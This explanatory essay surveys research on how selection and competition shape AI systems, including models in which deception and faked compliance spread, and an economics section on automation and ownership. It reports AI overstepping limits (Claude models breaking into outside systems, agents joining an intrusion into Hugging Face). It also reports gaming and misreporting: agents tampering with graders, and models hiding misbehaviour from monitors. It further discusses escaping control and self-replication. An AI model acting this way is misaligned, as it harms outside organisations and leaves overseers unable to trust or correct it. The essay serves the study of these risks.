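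Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model, even though humans reward the programs they prefer. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proved that, without mutation, selection raises average fitness in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. His result does not apply here because a program that designs its successor may produce something quite unlike itself. In Harris's simplest example, each program proposes a single successor. If every successor is slightly worse than its parent, fitness can decline towards zero because humans have nothing better to choose.

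Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the rate at which a program's whole line of descendants grows. In the long run, a program that designs good successors therefore beats one that is only good at its current job. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation A's line is larger, by 2 to 1.5. After two generations B's line leads by 2.25 to 2, and after ten by about 58 to 2.

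Harris proves that the population's average fitness does approach the highest value that any program in the tree can reach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and a condition he calls η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies like it. The locked copies preserve each good design until a better one outgrows it. Companies do something similar when they keep an old model available in case its replacement performs poorly.

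Maximum fitness may not be what people want, though. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the humans who evaluate them. He proves that under η-locking, when fitness has an upper limit, each part approaches its maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, the population approaches a fitness of 12. An equally capable but honest program has a fitness of 10, so its share shrinks by about a sixth per generation once the population is close to 12. Deception spreads even though humans control all the computing power in this model, because they reward it without realising.

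The proof assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, that neither interferes with the other, and that their contributions add up. But an agent might have to divert effort from its work to deception. Evaluators might also catch some deceivers and cut off their computing power. Selection would then favour the kinds of deception they miss, or honesty if they miss none. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and the possibility that programs adjust to human behaviour. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the measure, but they would gain nothing from deceiving human judges.

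Inaccurate automated tests can also favour harmful traits. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives each simulated model a set of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Models with better scores contribute more to the next generation. About 35% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive when scores were unrelated to true value, and none were when the two matched perfectly. Even at a correlation of 0.8, deceptive beliefs could become permanent.

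In another version, some harmful beliefs scored as well on average as the good ones. When these made up 10% of the pool models drew their beliefs from, about 32% of beliefs ended up deceptive, largely because selection removed harmless beliefs with low scores. Stricter selection made little difference. In simulations that allowed mutation, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators became more accurate and also kept changing the test.

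### An experiment with evolving agents

Hendrycks, Harris and Eicher rely on arguments, proofs and simulated beliefs. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on actual language models. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each round, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, involving multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

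Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The researchers applied one of two market rules. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. In the token condition, mistakes carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit per token of output. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude rewrote the prompts, with instructions to vary them but no information about the market.

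A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other agents chosen at random. This condition shows how rewriting changes prompts without selection. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
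|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When errors were heavily penalised, the surviving prompts contained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. When token use was heavily penalised, they contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with heavy token penalties, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

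Accuracy fell to 10% in the token condition, even though nothing in that condition rewarded wrong answers. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selection for short answers therefore made wrong answers common too. Being wrong didn't help any agent to survive, so by Hendrycks's stricter definition selection did not favour inaccuracy.

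Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition without any selection, which changes what one can infer from the other two conditions. The rise apparently occurred because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. It was not statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117), but it was before correction (p = 0.039), and ten runs is a small sample, so the rise may still be real.

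Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market, but if the neutral condition is the right baseline, selection explains only 27 of those points, the difference between the neutral condition's 67% and the market's 94%. By the same comparison, selection lowered accuracy in the token market by 57 points, more than the 27-point fall from the starting level, because it also overcame a tendency towards longer and better answers. The baseline is imperfect because the accuracy market replaced fewer than one agent per round on average, against two in the neutral condition, so rewriting had less opportunity to change its prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, all except the rise in token use in the accuracy market, where errors were fined.

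No agent in the experiment could have sought power, because agents couldn't trade, communicate or acquire anything beyond their pay. They had no memory, received no feedback and didn't know that they could go bankrupt. This design rules out scheming as an explanation for the results, but it also means that the experiment didn't test whether markets favour scheming. Agents in the token market could also keep earning with arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, which few real customers would keep paying for. The result is more relevant to work that customers rarely check, such as a long report whose sources nobody looks up.

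### Traits that come from training

Agents can also acquire harmful traits before they reach any market. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

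Anthropic examined its training process and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Its researchers suspect that reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, explains much of why some models cross boundaries more readily than others. But biased reasoning didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it.

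Commercial considerations played a part in one decision. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The first version's training included exercises that taught it to respect boundaries, for example by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for stopping. The second version's training left these exercises out and also penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it, expecting customers to agree. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

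This resembles the token market, because the company chose a model for its usability and more recklessness seems to have come with it. But this was only one decision, and the two versions differed in more than one way. Later models also improved. In simulations of a similar test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic credits better training tasks and more alignment training for the improvement. This corresponds to the last term of the Price equation, because the developer changed what the successors inherited. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents.

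### Traits beyond capability

Hendrycks lists four traits that could raise an agent's fitness: being useful, merely appearing useful, preserving itself and seeking power. There is less evidence for the traits later in the list.

There is reasonable evidence that agents benefit from appearing useful. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions between bids. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, and this won them more contracts. In a 2025 study by El and Zou, training agents to compete for an audience's approval also made them behave more harmfully. Neither result comes from a population in which successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones, but both suggest that deceptive or harmful agents could have the advantage they would need to be favoured by selection. The thumbs-up ratings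 that Claude's users gave to potentially disempowering conversations also suggest this.

Results on cooperation are mixed. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a donation game for ten generations and kept the more successful half each time. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those based on GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5. However, the design couldn't separate the effect of selection from a bias in how new agents wrote their strategies. Cooperation between agents also isn't always good for people. In a 2026 study by Tian, two agents learned to coordinate their prices using strategic advice from an AI system.

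The claim that competition favours self-preservation rests mostly on an argument. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so much a part of a company's daily operations that switching it off would be disruptive. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if the system has no desire to survive. Old software has long outlived its usefulness because it was hard to remove. None of the experiments above tested whether AI agents that are hard to remove become more common.

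Pilgrim's results are not evidence for or against the idea that competition favours power-seeking, because the agents had no chance to seek power. Hendrycks reasons that an agent with more resources and influence serves its creator better, so more people adopt it. Researchers could test this by letting agents acquire money or authority that their task doesn't require, copying the most profitable agents, and checking whether the behaviour spreads faster than in a neutral condition. Agents could also gain power without seeking it, if firms give them bank accounts and staff because they are good at their jobs.

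## Whether humans still choose which AI systems spread

A firm that gives an AI agent a bank account has also chosen that agent over others. If people make all such choices, they could breed AI systems for obedience, as they have bred dogs. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this comparison to argue against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they think Hendrycks's conclusion depends on the narrower case of selection that nobody directs.

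### Breeding for docility

Poodles meet Lewontin's conditions just as wolves do. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting traits. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so docile dogs usually do better.

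The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. In the most Darwinian kind, changes are small and undirected, and each individual inherits its traits from only a few parents. AI engineers, by contrast, redesign large parts of a system at once, borrow ideas from competitors and can partly predict what a change will do. Above all, people with foresight decide which systems to keep. For example, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other language models in the wild.

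Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich stress that something domesticated can still be dangerous. Breeders have selected some dogs for viciousness, and an army that kept copying its deadliest AI system would be domesticating it too. Domestication would therefore give some protection to whoever does the breeding, but much less to everyone else.

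A capable agent might work out what humans are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an agent that is already selfish would have a reason to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and responding. This is a good reply about agents with secret ambitions, but in Harris's model deception spreads without such ambitions, even though humans control all the computing power.

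### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Competition might force developers to breed dangerous systems even if none of them wants to. Boudry and Friederich reply with examples of two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, under national and international regulation. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that a race to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

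These cases show that competition does not always make technology more dangerous. But plane crashes make the news, so airlines with poor security eventually lose customers. The developer of an AI system that gives bad advice to thousands of companies may never lose any, because the bad advice can go unnoticed.

Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between nuclear power and AI. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while general-purpose AI can fail in many more ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than the inside of an AI model. Yet breeders worked for millennia without understanding genes, though they sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous new varieties of potato. Boudry and Friederich conclude that these differences make AI harder to regulate but give no reason to expect it to be selfish.

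Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that reproduce without supervision. If such systems copied themselves with variations and competed for computing power and money over many generations, the survivors could seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and accept that an accident or a malicious person could cause it. They add that highly intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but humans would still have lost control of it.

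### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. According to the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction in breeder scenarios, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is a small simulated ecosystem in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of the parasites, although nobody selected for them.

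Müller and his co-authors doubt that humans can stay in charge of AI the way breeders stay in charge of animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected animals for traits that didn't help them escape human control, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Imperfect control makes this worse because it favours systems that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

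Boudry answered in *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal that condenses a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring ambition, but weaker evidence about agents with bank accounts and internet access, because a chess program can only play chess.

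The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller and his co-authors think the spread of these models looks more like ecology than farming, since users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions spread. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. Some will select for harmful traits, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes addictive, but he blames that harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution. The tobacco example makes human selection less reassuring, though, because people controlled every step of cigarette production and smokers still died.

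Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They wrote that these abilities had not evolved, but could allow AI systems to go from being bred by humans to evolving in an ecosystem. They want regulators to act before the evidence is conclusive, because the worst outcome is the collapse of society.

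Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also harm people, as when opposition to nuclear energy led to tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also denies that language models deceive people in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds. That may be true of a single copy in a single conversation, but developers use tests to decide which versions to release, so a version that misleads the testers may get copied more. Boudry's stronger argument, from an earlier essay, is that laboratories retrain models when they find deception. Deception is therefore a disadvantage for a model whenever they find it.

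All four authors regard unsupervised reproduction as dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They mainly disagree about how close current AI development is to an ecosystem, and about whether breeding for intelligence brings it closer. For example, they interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. In this system, a language model rewrites the code of AI agents, and agents that do well on programming tests produce more successors. Müller and his co-authors think such methods are slowly moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that although AI creates the variation, people chose the tests and so still decide what counts as success.

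Szathmáry warns that if some systems do escape, evolving AI could replace or dominate humanity. Boudry instead expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. His prediction depends on the obedient systems staying obedient and roughly as capable as their targets.

### A model in which helping humans pays

None of this establishes how strong human selection must be to keep AI systems helpful. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He wanted it to include two factors he thought Hendrycks had neglected: people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, and they can offer AI systems contracts that reward good work, as they do with human employees. If a system did no useful work, people might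 stop investing in it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model that includes the first of these and part of the second. The model has competing lineages of AI systems, such as families of models that share weights and data centres. Each lineage has many instances, and each instance is a fixed amount of computing power. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an instance is either aligned, and uses a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, or self-directed, and uses all of them to make more copies. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*).

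Alignment would soon disappear if nothing else intervened. It might make people richer and better able to support AI, but self-directed lineages would also benefit from that support without contributing to it.

The risk of a shared failure can rescue alignment. Each generation has probability *p* of a shock that hits every instance in a lineage at once. For example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem in September 2026, and a fault in something they all depended on could have stopped them all. After a shock, a lineage continues only if instances are restored. Its own ability to restore an instance is *h*_A, and humans can add *h*_H. Humans try to help the aligned instances but make mistakes, so an aligned instance gets their help with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*.

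Because growth compounds, one catastrophic loss can cancel many good generations. In the long run, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth. If a share *f* of a lineage's instances are aligned, this average is:

*I*(*f*) = *p* log[(1 − *s*)*h*_H + *h*_A + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*_H] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)]

More alignment raises the first term, which covers shocks, and lowers the second, which covers normal times. The best share for the lineage is:

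*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*) + *h*_A/*h*_H]/(2*s* − 1)

If this value is below zero, selection favours no alignment, and if it is above one, selection favours full alignment. Alignment works like insurance with a premium of *c*. It is worth more when shocks are common and *c* is low, and less if a lineage gets protection without incurring *c*, either because humans restore the wrong instances or because the lineage can restore itself.

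This gives two thresholds. For any alignment to persist, human targeting must be more accurate than:

*s*_min = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*_A/*h*_H) + *p*]/[(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

Equivalently, the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do for it, must stay below:

*h*_max = (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

Suppose shocks hit 2% of generations and alignment costs 10% of an instance's resources. The formulas then give these results:

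| Accuracy of human targeting | Aligned share if AI can't restore itself | Self-restoration at which alignment disappears (as a share of human restoration) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | none needed |

Even people who never make a mistake get help from only one AI instance in five. People who are right 85% of the time get help from no instances, even though the AI depends on them completely. Dependence on humans is therefore not enough to make AI systems helpful, contrary to what Butler hoped in 1863.

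The numbers are this low partly because humans in this example help only after a disaster. Lo and Zhao also consider rewards in normal times, worth a fraction *B* of an instance's usual output. If (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, selection favours full alignment. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Customers who pay for useful AI already provide something like this reward, so the table is a better guide to services that no customer pays for, such as protecting strangers from harm. Unlike the agents in Cowen's contracts, the AI systems in the model don't respond strategically to incentives.

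### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage of AI systems could spend its resources on its own backups instead of on helping humans. Selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. In the model, alignment stays constant as backups gradually improve, then drops to zero once backups give more protection than helping humans does for the same resources.

Growth alone can have the same effect if people have a fixed capacity to restore AI systems. Suppose humans target their help perfectly, and a lineage can restore itself only 5% as well as humans can restore each instance. With the values in the table, alignment disappears once the AI population grows slightly more than fourfold, because each instance then gets slightly less than a quarter of the human help it got before. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help.

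People may also stop rewarding the right systems. Finding out which ones behaved well takes time and money. Lo and Zhao compare people who do this checking with people who help AI systems indiscriminately. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, checking is a public good, and the people who do it become a smaller and smaller share of the population because they alone spend the time and money. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. A few checkers can't change how AI systems behave, so they get nothing back for their effort.

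Companies face a similar problem. One that pays for a thorough audit of its AI supplier may improve the product for all the supplier's customers, including competitors that paid nothing. But Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, and real societies have faster ways to pay for public goods, such as the taxes that fund food inspectors. The more realistic danger is that evaluation gets too little money, especially if the companies that would be taxed to fund it can block the tax.

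### Alignment that is too weak

Alignment can survive selection without being strong enough for humans to survive. In the model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down, and both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The aligned share that humans need is:

*f*_req = (β₋ − γ_H/Λ_∞)/(β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity, γ_H is the human growth rate without AI, and Λ_∞ is the limit of AI's influence as it becomes very abundant. If the benefit and harm are equally large and AI's influence has no limit, humans need half of all AI activity to be aligned. With the costs and risks in the table, at most 20% is aligned. Alignment then persists indefinitely while the human population shrinks towards zero, provided that AI can outgrow humanity without human help.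 Selection leads to the amount of alignment that is best for the AI lineage, and human needs affect that amount only through the help people give AI.

In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, humans needed an aligned share of 32% and got 20%, but the AI systems couldn't restore themselves. As the human population fell, fewer people were left to repair AI after shocks, so the AI population collapsed and the humans recovered. When AI could restore itself, the outcome depended partly on luck. In 52% of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, alignment became strong enough within ten human generations. Frequent early failures could help the humans by slowing AI's growth while people built up their ability to restore it.

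Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the parameters. They also assume AI's effects on human population growth instead of deriving them from wages, prices or access to land.

### What direct control can achieve

Besides repairing the systems they like, breeders can refuse to copy the others. Lo and Zhao examine this in a version of the model without shocks or rewards, in which humans reduce the number of copies of any system they judge to be self-directed. A system can still obey or ignore the humans, but it can now also spend resources to look aligned or to copy itself outside their control.

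Suppose real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking compliance reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Suppose also that the evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that neither fake compliance nor escape. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of a self-directed system that faces no penalty.

| Reduction in copies | Self-directed | Compliant | Fakes compliance | Escapes control |
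|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty isn't worth avoiding, and a very strong one favours fakes because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, while fakes always pass. Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Fewer mistakes would raise the upper limit. If evaluators made half as many and faking still carried a 15% disadvantage, compliance would win even under a total ban on copying systems judged to be self-directed.

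Something similar has already happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

People also have to keep controlling which AI systems spread. If they stop restricting copies and then help all AI systems indiscriminately, fully aligned systems again decline relative to self-directed ones. If full alignment reduces a system's relative rate of copying by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). The decline would be slower, or wouldn't happen, if people kept rewarding good behaviour accurately.

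### Who does the selecting today

Today's AI systems are mostly under breeder conditions, meaning that humans choose which ones spread. Lo and Zhao write that humans still have considerable influence over which systems are deployed, funded and replicated. Developers decide which models to train and release, and customers decide which ones to pay for. Anthropic's choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5 was a typical example. The company later regretted its choice, which shows that humans can control the selection and still choose badly.

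AI systems already influence which systems people choose to spread, mainly by affecting the evidence people rely on. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a developer copies the agents with the best grades, agents that can change their grades can influence which ones are copied, even though a human approves the decision.

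AI systems also increasingly help to produce the variants that people choose from. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate many versions of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. This speeds up improvement. But if the evaluation measures the wrong thing, testing more versions leads the agents to the wrong behaviour faster. Their scores keep rising, so a person who approves the final version based on those scores would not see the problem. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

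Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest how to tell when breeding is giving way to an ecosystem. They would check whether a system can:

- create new instances by itself;
- pass on prompts, memories, code or other traits;
- vary those traits, for example by rewriting its own instructions;
- face selection, whether from tests, markets or attempts to shut it down;
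- act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

Many current agents have some version of the last four, but outside tests they mainly lack independent reproduction. An agent may start copies of itself to divide a task, but a person or company normally pays for the computing power and can stop paying. An AI system that earned enough to rent its own servers, under an account nobody else could close, would no longer depend on humans to reproduce.

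Human influence over which AI systems spread could shrink a lot even while humans kept the final say. Anthropic's Claude can already buy supplies for small businesses, and an agent with similar authority over software could choose which AI models a company uses. The owner would still set the budget and could overrule the choice. But if millions of owners accepted their agents' recommendations, AI systems would be making many of the decisions about which AI systems spread.

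Competition also limits the people who select AI systems' traits, much as it limits firms that want to stop delegating to AI. Each laboratory controls its own models and can withdraw a reckless one, but customers can then switch to a rival's equally reckless model. No laboratory therefore controls which traits become common across the market.

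## Who owns the income when AI agents do the work

An AI system would need an income to rent its own servers, but the income from AI agents' work currently belongs to people and companies. Economists divide a country's income into wages, which people earn by working, and capital income, such as profits, rent and interest, which people earn from what they own. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence as AI takes over the work that now earns people about 60% of US income.

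When AI agents replace human workers, the income once paid as wages goes elsewhere, and whether the agents win economic power depends on who receives it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still benefit through ownership, government redistribution or a universal basic income, but they expect AI systems to command a growing share of resources. They also mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

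### Wages under full automation

Experts disagree about whether AI will replace paid work on that scale. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) traces the disagreement to two questions: how soon AI will do most work tasks reliably in real companies, and how many new jobs it will create. About 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940, which is a good reason to expect more new professions. But Stanford researchers found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Economists who model full automation set this dispute aside by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do everything, then work out what follows.

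*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as small tasks that take different amounts of computing to automate. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task humans can.) Because the tasks complement each other, the ones that still need people limit output, which makes labour scarce and valuable. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Building more machines also raises wages, as long as labour is scarcer than machines.

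The table applies their formula to an economy with one worker, who would produce one unit of output without machines. One machine can do as much of an automated task as the worker could. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, is one half.

| Machines per worker | Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
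| 4 | 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 9 | 80% | 9 | 3.24 | 36% |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100% | 100 | 1 | 1% |

With four machines per worker, the wage falls from 2.56 to 1 as automation rises from 60% to 80%, even though a fifth of tasks still need people. Adding machines raises the wage to 3.24, until further automation lowers it again. Once machines can do every task, adding more raises output but not the wage.

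Wages in this model can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if human tasks have a maximum complexity, wages collapse when machines reach it, however much people save. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises a simulation in which full automation takes about 20 years. Wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, while the economy ends up growing 18% a year. Society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

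Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but not about labour's share of income. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, without which growth eventually stops, from supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts. In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If all work is of this kind, output is:

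*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*)*H*(*s*))

An economy has *Q* units of computing power and *H*(*s*) people with skill *s*. Each unit of computing produces *A* units of output, and replicating one of those people in their most demanding task takes CEU(*s*) units of computing. The person's wage is *A* × CEU(*s*), the value of the computing that their work saves. If the computing needed to replace an accountant rents for $30,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. The wage doesn't fall to zero because the computers have other uses.

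As computing power grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of the computers. If the computers' power doubled every year, it would match that of the brains in about 16 years, and seven years later labour's share could be no more than about 1%. This is a rough illustration, because a computer may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do a person's job.

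Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could form a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also depend on machines that the owners can put to other uses, and wages can collapse. Even in Restrepo's model, people could be better paid than they are today and still receive almost none of the national income.

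### Davidson's objection

AI agents own nothing in either model. The income that workers lose goes to the people who own the machines and computing power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson uses this point to argue that AI agents will not take economic power from humanity as a whole, even if human work becomes worthless.

- AI agents earn no wages. All income is then capital income, and it goes to human owners. The owners don't need to be good investors, because they can have AI invest for them.
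- AI agents earn wages, but copying drives the wages down. If an agent earns $10 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, it is profitable to run another copy. Copies multiply until an agent earns barely more than $2, all of which it spends on computing, so it can't save.
- AI agents still earn well above their running costs. The state can then tax this income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

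Davidson also doubts that competition would lead people to give assets to AI agents. A firm may have to let an agent make money without supervision to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't have to let the agent keep the money. This is a serious problem for the competitive argument's fourth premise, that delegation passes power to the agents.

Davidson concludes that economic power would concentrate among people who own capital, who may be a small fraction of humanity. He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The factor of ten is his judgement, from a post he calls rough notes.

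The objection is little comfort to people who live on wages. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. This would give people a lasting income without new payments from the state every year. At a return of 5%, though, the state would have to give each person $600,000 to provide $30,000 a year. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income it produces.

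### Ownership without control

In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that people may own income in name but have little say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a lot of influence over customs duties and could spend the revenue. The authority still works in the king's name, but the king no longer controls the money.

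Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The example therefore shows that ownership can become a formality, but not that this happens unnoticed. The king's opponents also wanted power for themselves, whereas an aligned agent would hand over the money when its owner asked.

Whether owners can spend the money is a good test of how much economic power they have kept. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI-run company made its profit, but receives a dividend and spends it on a house, has economic power. An owner who can't get the money out, perhaps because the agent always finds a good reason to reinvest it, has much less power than their wealth on paper would suggest. Davidson argues that if AI agents have no spare income, the economy will build computer chips only as far as this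 helps to produce what people want.

The owner also needs a state that enforces property rights. Kulveit argued that people would depend on the state much more if they lived on investments or redistributed taxes. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Another commenter pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, unlike someone whose work has no value. Davidson's objection therefore assumes that people keep control of the state after they stop earning wages.

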